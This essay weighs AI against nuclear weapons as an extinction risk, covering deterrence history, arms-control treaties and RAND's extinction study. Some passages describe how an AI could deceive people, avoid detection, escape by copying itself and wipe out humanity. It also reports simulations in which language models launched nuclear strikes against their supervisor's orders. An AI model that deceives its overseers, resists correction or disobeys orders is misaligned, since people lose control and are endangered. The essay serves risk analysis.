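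Harari assumes less about what the technology can do, and part of his version is out of date. He called the AI systems of 2024 "idiots" outside their narrow fields. A year later, Hiscott described systems that drafted legal briefs, solved advanced mathematical problems and diagnosed illnesses at an expert level.

### How much people decide in a nuclear launch

Today, a nuclear bomb does harm only when people decide to use it, but they may have little room for judgment. The United States and Russia both keep the option of launching on warning, which means firing missiles after satellites and radar indicate an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. A leader who did so would have a few minutes to act on those readings, would choose among plans that officers had drawn up long before, and could start the war because of a false alarm.

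The Soviet Union went further in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter, which Western writers nicknamed the Dead Hand. According to former Soviet officers, leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the high command, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet leaders reportedly considered and rejected a version with no people in it. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

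In a fully automatic version, the only human decision would have come years earlier, when engineers connected the sensors to the missiles, and nobody could have reconsidered on the day. A weapon with no agency can therefore kill without a fresh human decision. But such a machine would follow a fixed rule. An engineer who wanted to disconnect it would have to get past its guards, but would not have to outwit the machine. Automation makes a nuclear war easier to start, but the missiles would do no more damage than any others.

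Governments could still bring agency into the chain of command by putting capable AI there. About a dozen people who know the subject warned a reporter for Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* that mixing AI with nuclear systems was inevitable and had probably begun. General Anthony Cotton, then in charge of American nuclear forces, had said that those forces needed AI, though using AI need not mean letting it decide when to launch.

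### Bombs belong to states

It makes more sense to compare an AI with a nuclear-armed state than with a warhead, because the warhead belongs to a state, and states have goals, adapt to obstacles and can strike more than once. Harari himself likens states and armies to organisms whose cells are people. In principle, a government could hold back some of its submarines' missiles for weeks and then fire them at places that had escaped the first attack.

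No state is known to have tried to kill everyone. Leaders have obvious reasons not to, since they have families, need somewhere to live, and usually fight to rule something afterwards. Even governments that committed genocide targeted particular groups and relied on many people to help carry out the killing.

A state also loses its power to kill as its people die. Submarine crews run out of food, and missiles need technicians, who need electricity and farmers. Harari similarly points out that even the most brilliant physicist can't build a bomb without miners, engineers and people to feed them all. A nuclear-armed state that tried to exterminate humanity would probably collapse long before it finished.

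Having goals does not by itself make AI worse than nuclear weapons, since the people who control the weapons have goals too. The more important difference is that an AI might eventually not need people. If it always depended on human workers to run its power stations and repair its computers, it would have much the same reason as a government to stop short of killing everyone.

### The objection that AI is a tool

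Some critics deny that AI has any agency. In *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) responds directly to Harari. Margaryan argues that agents act with forethought and intention and monitor and reflect on their own conduct, which machines can't currently do. In Margaryan's view, AI is an advanced tool that should stay under human control, and describing it as a rival takes agency away from individuals and gives it to machines or, more accurately, to the people who design and control them.

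*Harari Is Reading the Real Risk of AI Wrong*, an essay in Electe's company newsletter, makes the point about responsibility more bluntly, arguing that such language mostly serves to excuse the people who make the decisions. The choice of words also affects whether people try to contain AI as an alien mind or to change the bad incentives it serves as a tool.

Social media is the disputed example. Harari says that companies told their algorithms to keep people on the site for longer, and the algorithms found that hatred and outrage would do it, though nobody had asked for either. The Electe essayist replies that outrage was a means to revenue, a goal that people chose in a meeting. Both accounts can be correct, because people set the goal and a program found a way to reach it that they had not chosen. That is a simple form of agency, even if the program did not reflect on what it was doing.

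Margaryan's definition is stricter and may be the right one for deciding whether a machine deserves blame. But a system can be dangerous without meeting it, because one that notices when its plan has failed and finds another can be hard to stop whether or not it reflects on its conduct. MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, and AI companies want systems that can do this because such systems are useful.

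A thoughtless agent can still do harm. Gardels compares Harari's AI bureaucrats to Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who helped organise the Holocaust. According to the philosopher Hannah Arendt, Eichmann never really thought about what he was doing.

The worry about responsibility is sound, but it doesn't depend on AI being a tool. If a dog bites a child, its owner may well be responsible, even though nobody told the dog to bite. A company can likewise be responsible for an AI agent it chose to build and release. The tool view is also only slightly reassuring about extinction, because a person who wanted to kill everyone could supply the goal. This is close to Michael Nielsen's view that the danger comes from the power superintelligence would give, whoever directs it.

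### What AI could do that 12,000 warheads can't

An agent without effective means is no threat to the species. ÓhÉigeartaigh explains that to cause human extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment people inhabit, leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, and defeat efforts to understand it and respond.

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND Corporation, May 2025) examines whether and how AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They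 then looked for a scenario that would prove them wrong. They did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the researchers first considered three ways AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government could give AI a part in launch decisions. An AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, using faked technical data or propaganda that made a strike seem necessary. It could also hack into the control systems if safeguards were weak. The researchers found no plausible way for any of these to cause human extinction.

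Vermeer's explanation is that the weapons themselves are limited. Even if an AI fired all of the roughly 12,000 warheads at the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

The finding on pathogens was less comforting, because the researchers could not rule out extinction by this route or determine whether it was likely. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave far more than the few thousand survivors that Vermeer thinks could be enough for the species to recover. But his team judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The difficulty would be reaching isolated communities, whose members the AI would have to find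 and kill after the pandemic had removed the workers who kept its electricity and computers running.

Their third scenario was malicious geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to do harm. Vermeer thinks people could survive even greatly accelerated warming from carbon dioxide, if necessary by moving to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. He says that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could make the whole earth uninhabitable. The report calls this a true extinction threat that might disprove the hypothesis, but its authors were unsure what part AI would play in it.

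That quantity looks too small. Over a century, the industrial gas sulphur hexafluoride warms the planet about 24,000 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. By that measure, 300 million tonnes would equal about 7 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, almost three times what people have emitted since 1850. That would probably warm the world by several more degrees, a disaster, but the polar regions should remain habitable. The estimate is crude, and feedbacks such as thawing permafrost could add to the warming. Still, an AI might have to produce much more gas than Vermeer suggests, and a larger operation would be harder to hide.

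From these scenarios the researchers drew up four things that an AI would need:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or launch systems;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and to avoid detection until it was too late;
- the ability to keep itself running without people.

Vermeer says that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. He also thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to, because developers are trying to make systems more autonomous and have already observed that AI can scheme and deceive.

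### What the study means for the ranking

People who rank AI first can find support in the study. The researchers found that nuclear weapons would not cause extinction even if an AI were free to use all of them, while pathogens and greenhouse gases might. They also concluded that extinction would not be plausible in any of the scenarios unless some actor intended it and took further steps to achieve it, which a warhead cannot do.

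The same findings also support the sceptics, because the requirements are so demanding. An AI that wanted to exterminate humanity but still needed human technicians would have to keep them alive. One that controlled laboratories but could not hide what it was doing would give people time to stop it. Vermeer regards pandemics and nuclear war as more tangible concerns than AI doom. He opposes halting AI development because he thinks that would give up large benefits to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the strongest greenhouse gases, improve disease monitoring and invest in AI safety research.

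Nuclear weapons could also matter more as part of a larger attack. The report suggests that a pathogen might not need to kill more than 99 percent of people if an AI also fired nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. The weapons would then contribute to extinction in a way they can't in an ordinary war, because the AI would be choosing targets in order to leave nobody alive. Separate work by RAND warns that, if robots become common, a single software update could turn millions of them into bodies for hostile AI. That would make it easier for an AI to hunt survivors and to manage without human workers.

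In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organisation, objected to the study by asking why an AI more intelligent than the researchers should limit itself to the three methods they considered. This is a fair warning about what the study can rule out, but it is not evidence that a better method exists. One reader replied that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked for an example.

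The organisation's stronger objection is that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, only about 0.01 percent of the country's 9 million inhabitants. An AI that gained control through fear could bring about extinction later, by any method and at any speed. But Britain fought on after German bombing killed about 43,000 British civilians in 1940 and 1941, roughly seven times the Dutch share of the population. The Dutch also surrendered to an invading army that could occupy the country, so an AI would still need people or robots to enforce its rule.

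Another reader complained that the reply had changed the subject from extinction to loss of control. The complaint matters if the question is about extinction alone. But permanent AI rule would be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived, and RAND's study does not estimate how likely that is.

Soares argues that an AI could cause human extinction as a side effect, which would remove RAND's requirement that the AI aim at extinction. People have often destroyed species without meaning to. Engineers flooded marshes in Florida to control mosquitoes near the Kennedy Space Center, which helped wipe out the dusky seaside sparrow that nested there. The last one died in 1987. An AI whose factories covered the world's farmland could do something similar to people. But it would first have to run mines, factories and power stations without human workers, which is the hardest of RAND's four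 requirements.

If an AI did reach that point, its growth might have no obvious limit. *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* contrasts a nuclear explosion, which has a blast radius, with an AI whose industry could keep expanding until it ran short of matter and energy in the solar system. This assumes the AI has "uncontested control of the world". Other capable AI systems, and the people using them, might stop it much earlier.

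Vitalik Buterin raises this possibility in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), which addresses a widely read scenario of AI takeover. In the scenario's worst ending, an AI fills the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In 2030 it secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons, activates them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the people left in bunkers and submarines. Buterin objects that the scenario gives only one side "AI superpowers". He thinks that if the defenders had powerful AI too, killing everyone with engineered diseases would be far from certain.

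## Does the record since 1945 show that nuclear danger can be managed?

People who rank nuclear weapons below AI also cite history. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although nuclear powers have fought many wars and confronted one another for decades. The world's stock of warheads has fallen by more than four-fifths since its peak in 1986. Treaties limited nuclear tests, the spread of weapons to new states, and the number of warheads the two largest powers could deploy.

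These facts support a low ranking only if deterrence and arms control, rather than luck, prevented nuclear war and are likely to keep preventing it.

### How mutual deterrence works

A government considering an attack has to weigh what it would gain against what it would lose if the victim struck back. When two states can each destroy the other's cities, neither can expect a gain worth the loss.

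Deterrence works only if a country would still have weapons to retaliate with after an attack. Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles at known sites. Each missile carries three warheads, and one warhead is enough to destroy a missile on the ground. Either side could fire 34 missiles, destroy all 100 of the other's and have 66 left. In a crisis, both would have a reason to shoot first, and each would know that the other had the same reason. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

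If each side moved 20 of its missiles to submarines that nobody can find, a first strike would no longer disarm the other side, because its submarines could still fire back 60 warheads. This second-strike capability steadies a crisis by letting both sides wait. By the same logic, weapons that can destroy an enemy's missiles, and defences that can shoot them down, may make everyone less safe, even if the state that builds them only wants to protect itself.

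But deterrence depends on leaders wanting to survive and knowing who attacked them. It does little to stop small wars, and may even encourage them if each side trusts the other not to escalate. It also requires forces that can retaliate quickly, and the readier they are, the more damage a false alarm could do.

### The agreements and the fall in stockpiles

| Agreement | What it did | Position in December 2026 |
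|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Banned nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Allowed only five members to have nuclear weapons and committed them to negotiate on disarmament | In force, without India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea |
| SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Froze the number of American and Soviet long-range missile launchers and restricted missile defences | The freeze expired in 1977, and the US left the other treaty in 2002 |
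| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | Eliminated 2,692 American and Soviet ground-launched missiles | Ended in 2019 |
| START I (1991) | Limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules, with inspections | Expired in 2009 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | Bans all nuclear explosions | Not in force |
| New START (2010) | Limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads | Expired in February 2026 |

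The strongest evidence that nuclear danger can be managed is how few states have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the warheads they inherited from the Soviet Union. The Non-Proliferation Treaty explains only part of this, because American protection also gave allies such as Germany and Japan less reason to build their own weapons.

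The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has worked well even though it is not in force. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before it opened for signature in 1996, over half of them American, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Since then, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested nuclear weapons.

The fall in nuclear stockpiles is weaker evidence for arms control than it looks. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the reduction happened in the 1990s. The Cold War had just ended, and both sides had thousands of weapons they no longer wanted. In 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev withdrew large numbers of short-range weapons through parallel promises, without a treaty. Better relations made the cuts possible. Treaties, which officials often credit for the reduction,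 made some of the cuts verifiable and harder to reverse.

The total number of warheads still falls each year, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for use has risen about 5 percent, from a low of 9,272 in 2017 to 9,745. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026), this number grew in 2025 for the ninth year in a row.

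### Cuba in 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the US Navy surrounded the island. On October 27, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. The American crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine was stiflingly hot, its batteries were low and it had lost contact with Moscow.

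Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped calm Savitsky, and the submarine surfaced instead.

Historians can't be sure how close this came to a launch. Orlov's account became widely known only in 2002, and other Soviet submarine officers have doubted that Savitsky gave the order. Arkhipov himself said the dangerous moment came after the submarine surfaced, when American aircraft flew low and fired close to it. Even a nuclear attack on American ships might not have led to a wider war, though the risk of escalation was especially high that day.

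Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later judged that the risk had been small, though still too large for comfort. Bundy's view has some support, since Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, both looked hard for a way out and found one. But neither controlled everything. American officials considered invading Cuba without knowing that Soviet troops there had about 100 short-range nuclear weapons.

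The American and Soviet governments learned from the Cuban missile crisis. In 1963 they set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow and agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite signaled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm because he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radar then detected nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

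The alarm came at a bad time, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner and killed all 269 people on board. Some specialists consider the alarm the closest the world has come to an accidental nuclear war.

Others think this exaggerates Petrov's role. He could not launch anything, and a report of an attack would have gone to more senior officers, who could have waited for radar confirmation. Russia said in 2006 that neither country would have decided to launch on the evidence of a single system. That may have been the procedure, but Petrov's report meant that no one had to follow it, and nervous leaders with ten minutes left might not have waited for the radar.

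Historians disagree even more about a NATO exercise that November, Able Archer 83, which rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet forces put some aircraft on higher alert. A secret American review in 1990 concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". In 2020 the historian Simon Miles used Soviet-bloc archives to argue that Moscow had never really expected an attack.

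Sceptics are right that several more things would have had to go wrong in each of these cases for a nuclear war to start. But ten incidents that each had a 1 in 100 chance of starting one would together have had a nearly 10 percent chance.

### Waltz and Sagan

The American political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan had the best-known debate about what explains the record. In 1981 Waltz proposed that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons to more states might make the world safer. He and Sagan argued over the idea in their 1995 book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*.

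Waltz thought that leaders start conventional wars because they can hope to win without heavy losses. Nuclear weapons remove that hope, because any leader can see that losing even a few cities would be a disaster. A modest chance of retaliation is enough to deter a state, and its leaders don't need to be wise as long as they want to stay alive and in power. On this account, the long peace is unsurprising, and small arsenals would have kept it as well as large ones.

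Sagan replied that the people who handle nuclear weapons work in large organisations, which follow routines, protect their own interests and hide mistakes. Military officers may favour striking before a rival grows stronger, or fail to ensure that their forces could survive an attack. Complicated systems also fail in ways their designers did not foresee.

Sagan had searched American military records for an earlier book, *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and found many such failures. During the Cuban crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. The wrong alarm sounded at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had started. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them.

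Sagan and Waltz could both find support in later events. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and were fighting in the mountains of Kashmir a year later, after Pakistani troops crossed the line that divides the region. Sagan could point out that nuclear weapons had not prevented a war and that the Pakistani army had started it with little thought for where it might lead, while Waltz could answer that the war stayed small.

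The two explanations are largely compatible. Fear of retaliation may have made deliberate attacks very unlikely while leaving a risk of accidents that the world has been lucky to escape. Waltz's theory explains well why Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted to stop, but it is less helpful for understanding B-59, where the danger was that somebody under attack would think the war had already begun.

Deterrence also does not explain every case of restraint. The United States lost in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, without using nuclear weapons against enemies that had none. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this restraint partly to a taboo, a shared sense that using the weapons is unacceptable. If she is right, the record depends partly on attitudes, which can weaken.

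### What 81 years can show

Some forecasters in the 2022 tournament applied the rule of three to this record, which approximates an exact calculation. If the yearly risk is a constant *p*, the chance of 81 years without nuclear use is (1 − *p*)⁸¹. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3.6 percent, which is the upper limit on the yearly risk at 95 percent confidence. The table shows what several yearly risks would imply.

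| Constant yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear use | Chance of at least one use in the next 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 8% |
| 1% | 44% | 55% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 95% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 99.98% |

The record since 1945 is strong evidence against a risk of 10 percent a year, but only weak evidence for 0.1 percent over 1 percent. Someone who began by thinking 0.1 and 1 percent equally likely should now favour 0.1 percent by only about two to one, even though the two rates imply very different futures.

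Most published estimates of the chance of nuclear war are near 1 percent a year. Ruhl (2023) combines a number of them in *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors, and gets 0.986 percent for nuclear war of any kind. Luisa Rodriguez's earlier average was 1.1 percent, with 0.38 percent for a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. The engineer Martin Hellman also suggests about 1 percent, with a range of 0.1 to 10. The top of that range is hard to believe as an average since 1945, because at 10 percent a year the chance of getting through 81 years without a nuclear war is about 1 in 5,000.

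The assumption of constant risk is plainly false, since October 1962 was more dangerous than October 1995. If Kennedy's lower figure of one in three was right, the Cuban missile crisis alone carried as much risk as 81 years at 0.5 percent a year. An average over the whole period is therefore a poor guide to the risk in any particular year, and a calm decade does not guarantee that the next crisis will end safely.

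The chance of catastrophe is also lower than the 55 percent chance of nuclear use, because one side might explode a single weapon over a battlefield and then stop. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 4 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. That estimate is consistent with a 1 percent yearly risk of nuclear use if about one nuclear conflict in fourteen kills that many people.

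### Survivorship bias

The record may also be a poor guide to the risk because only survivors can read it. If every nuclear war killed everyone, anyone looking back would find no nuclear war in the past, however high the risk had been. Researchers call this kind of survivorship bias an "anthropic shadow".

How much this bias matters depends on how many people would survive a nuclear war. Imagine 1,000 worlds like ours, each with a 1 percent chance of nuclear war each year. After 81 years, about 443 would have had no nuclear war and 557 would have had at least one. If every war caused extinction, all the worlds still inhabited would be ones that had no nuclear war. But if only one in a hundred of the 557 worlds suffered extinction, about 994 would still be inhabited, and 45 percent of those would have had no nuclear war. The share among all 1,000 worlds, which is free of the bias, is 44 percent.

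A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so the bias is small, and Ruhl agrees that it is not a strong objection to estimates based on history. The bias is larger if we count people instead of worlds. If each of the 557 worlds had lost half its population, about 61 percent of everyone alive would live in a world that had had no nuclear war. That makes the record somewhat weaker evidence of safety.

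A bigger worry is that the record since 1945 may reflect ordinary luck. Ruhl compares humanity to the winner of a coin-flipping contest, who should not conclude much from the win about the coin or their own skill.

### The end of New START

New START took effect in February 2011. Besides the limit of 1,550 warheads, it allowed each side 700 deployed launchers and 800 in total, and provided for inspections and regular data exchanges. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* records that the treaty permitted a single five-year extension, which the two governments agreed to in 2021.

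Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 over American support for Ukraine, and both sides stopped sharing data. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites later State Department reports that Russia did not greatly exceed the treaty's limits, though it may have gone over the warhead limit by a small number for parts of 2024. So the limits roughly held for three years after verification largely stopped.

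In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year. Donald Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. For the first time since 1972, no treaty capped the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. The following week, Russia's foreign minister said his country would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did.

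Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that American officials complained the treaty had ignored Russia's short-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. China answered that the two countries with the most warheads should cut theirs first.

The United States and Russia could both expand their deployed forces quickly, because many of their missiles carry fewer warheads than they could. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could add up to 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 400 to 500 to its submarines, a more realistic figure than the theoretical maximum. It could also load up to 800 weapons onto bombers, some of them within days. Russia could add about 400 warheads to land-based missiles, 200 to 300 to submarines and hundreds to bombers. If both countries added as many weapons as possible, their deployed forces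 would nearly double. The federation thinks this is very unlikely, but expects planners without reliable data to prepare for the worst.

Arms control will also be harder to negotiate than it was in the Cold War, when the American and Soviet governments usually kept it separate from their other disputes. Russia now refuses to keep them separate. China suspended its nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

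On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date for the dialogue and announced no talks on reducing their arsenals (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made the same declaration when they met in 1985 (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026).

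The Shenzhen declaration disappointed Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association. In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he writes that the three countries, with Britain and France, made a stronger statement in 2022 that included the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The same five countries have held formal discussions since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. The declaration is better than open hostility, but it sets no limits on nuclear weapons.

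### China's build-up

China added only about 20 warheads in 2025, but it is building launchers much faster. Kristensen and Korda estimate it already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, and the Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. China has traditionally stored its warheads apart from its missiles, but up to 34 may now be deployed.

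By Waltz's reasoning, China's new missiles could be stabilizing, because a country whose missiles can survive a surprise attack can wait before launching them. The new missiles may be safer from attack, but China is also developing an early-warning system to go with them, and such systems can produce false alarms like the one Petrov faced.

Three large arsenals may be harder to balance than two. In a review included in Ruhl's guide, James Scouras warns that forces large enough to deter one rival might not deter two acting together. If each state wants to match the other two combined, no set of numbers would satisfy all three. Suppose all three have 1,000 warheads and one builds up to 2,000 to match the other two. Each of the others then faces 3,000 and has a reason to build more. The states could avoid this by accepting that each needs only enough surviving warheads to retaliate, however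 many its rivals own.

Kristensen and colleagues think India, Pakistan, North Korea and the United Kingdom, which have smaller arsenals, are also adding warheads. France announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its stockpile by an undisclosed amount, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*.

### Tests and limited strikes

The long pause in nuclear testing is also under strain. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia both threatened to resume tests in late 2025. Trump had accused Russia and China of testing in secret, but both countries deny this. American officials allege that China set off a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. Kimball says the seismic data are inconclusive.

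An inspection of the site might settle the matter, but inspectors can't demand one until the treaty enters into force. That requires ratification by nine more states, including the United States, Russia and China. The monitoring network works better than the negotiators expected, but a very small explosion could still go undetected or look like an earthquake.

American plans for using nuclear weapons are also changing. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes a Pentagon review that would give more weight to short-range weapons and limited strikes in regional wars. It might also give less weight to "damage limitation", the attempt to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used. By the logic of second-strike capability, less emphasis on damage limitation would be reassuring, because Russia and China would have less reason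 to fear a disarming attack. But the emphasis on limited strikes could make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons first. The officials in charge say it would deter other countries from using them first, and nobody has tested either theory.

### How much of the low ranking depends on conditions that are ending

Toby Ord reviewed his estimates in 2024 and concluded, "Nuclear risk is up." In *The Precipice* he had written that a war between great powers within the decade seemed "almost unthinkable". Russia's invasion of Ukraine then brought nuclear powers much closer to fighting each other, though Ord thought this less dangerous than the Cuban Missile Crisis and said the tension had fallen from its peak. He thought people working on arms control might determine whether stockpiles rose a little or a lot.

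Events since have largely supported his view. New START expired without a successor, and the usable stockpile kept growing, though slowly. Other supports for the record remain, since the United States and Russia can still retaliate after a first strike, no nuclear state has broken the habit of non-use, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty is in force. The world also had no treaty limit on long-range weapons before 1972, but those years included the Cuban missile crisis.

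By Ord's estimates, AI would still rank first even if deterrence failed completely. If a full-scale nuclear war were certain this century, Ladish's upper limit would put the risk of extinction from it at 1 percent, a tenth of Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe from AI. A war could also do lasting damage to civilization without killing everyone, which would narrow the gap. But Ord ranks nuclear weapons low mainly because he expects humanity would survive and recover, and treaties contribute little to that expectation.

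The superforecasters' ranking is easier to reverse. They thought AI only about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100, so a fivefold rise in nuclear risk would make the two equal. Rodriguez's estimate of a 0.38 percent chance per year of a war between the United States and Russia comes to about 26 percent over the same period. If every such war killed at least a tenth of humanity, the chance of a catastrophe of that size would be more than six times the superforecasters' 4 percent. Applying their own ratio of extinctions to catastrophes would then raise the nuclear extinction risk to nearly 0.5 percent, above their 0.38 percent for AI. If only half of those wars killed that many people, the nuclear extinction risk would be about 0.24 percent, still below the figure for AI.

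## Could deterrence and arms control work for AI?

The long record of deterrence and arms control supports ranking AI above nuclear weapons only if similar restraints would fail against AI. Many people assume they would, but they are only partly right about the features of AI that lead them to think so. They reason that a bomb needs rare metal and a state to build it, while an AI model is a file on a company's computers.

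### Materials, owners, tests and uses

A nuclear weapon needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes a large plant. A trained AI model is a set of numbers called weights, and Makrehchi (2025) points out in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that models spread cheaply once someone releases those numbers. Finished models are therefore harder to contain than nuclear material, but the contrast is much weaker for new models, because training a leading one takes many thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, and three firms produce the fast memory these processors need. About a dozen states can enrich uranium, so production of advanced AI chips is more concentrated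 than uranium enrichment.

States own every nuclear weapon, while private companies lead the development of AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, take this contrast from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison and add that companies may give too little weight to national interests. The contrast holds today. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests new models before release only when their developers agree. But governments could change this by law. In 1946 Congress gave the US government ownership of all fissile material in the country, and companies could not own any until 1964.

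Monitoring stations around the world can detect a nuclear explosion, but a training run produces no such signal. Satellites can see a large data centre but not what its chips are computing. The research group Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to catalogue large data centres, and those it has identified hold about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Training runs are still harder to detect than nuclear tests, though nuclear programmes can be secretive too, and South Africa built its six bombs without openly testing one.

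A government that gives up a warhead loses no trade, whereas limits on AI would affect hospitals, banks and software companies. Fujimoto and Benz note that defence contractors now build military tools with commercial AI companies' frontier models, so civilian and military uses are hard to separate. Uranium also has both uses, but inspectors can measure how close a stockpile is to being usable in a bomb, because most power stations run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent and weapons typically use about 90 percent. Nobody has a comparable measure of how close an AI model is to being dangerous.

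### Retaliation against an AI that has escaped

Nuclear deterrence works on leaders who fear losing their cities and their own lives. An AI system that had copied itself to computers in several countries and no longer obeyed anyone would have no population to protect. A government could threaten to bomb the data centres it ran on, but the attack would kill people and wreck services the public depends on, while copies elsewhere kept running. Threatening the country that built the system would not work either, because the people there could no longer stop it.

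An AI that wanted to keep running might respond to a threat of shutdown if people could reliably switch off every copy. But people who could do that would still control the AI, and could switch it off without making threats.

Nuclear forces can also endanger their owners, as in the Soviet false alarm of 1983, so the distinction between a threat from an enemy and a threat from one's own system is less sharp than it sounds. It still matters because an AI system might resist being corrected, while a faulty satellite does not resist repair. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations from 2025 in which some of the 12 language models tested launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Those models are now old, and disobeying in a simulation is far easier than escaping from a company's computers, but the simulations show that AI systems can disobey orders, which no warhead has ever done.

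Deterrence would have to work earlier, on the people who might build such a system.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known plan for AI deterrence is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call their plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction".

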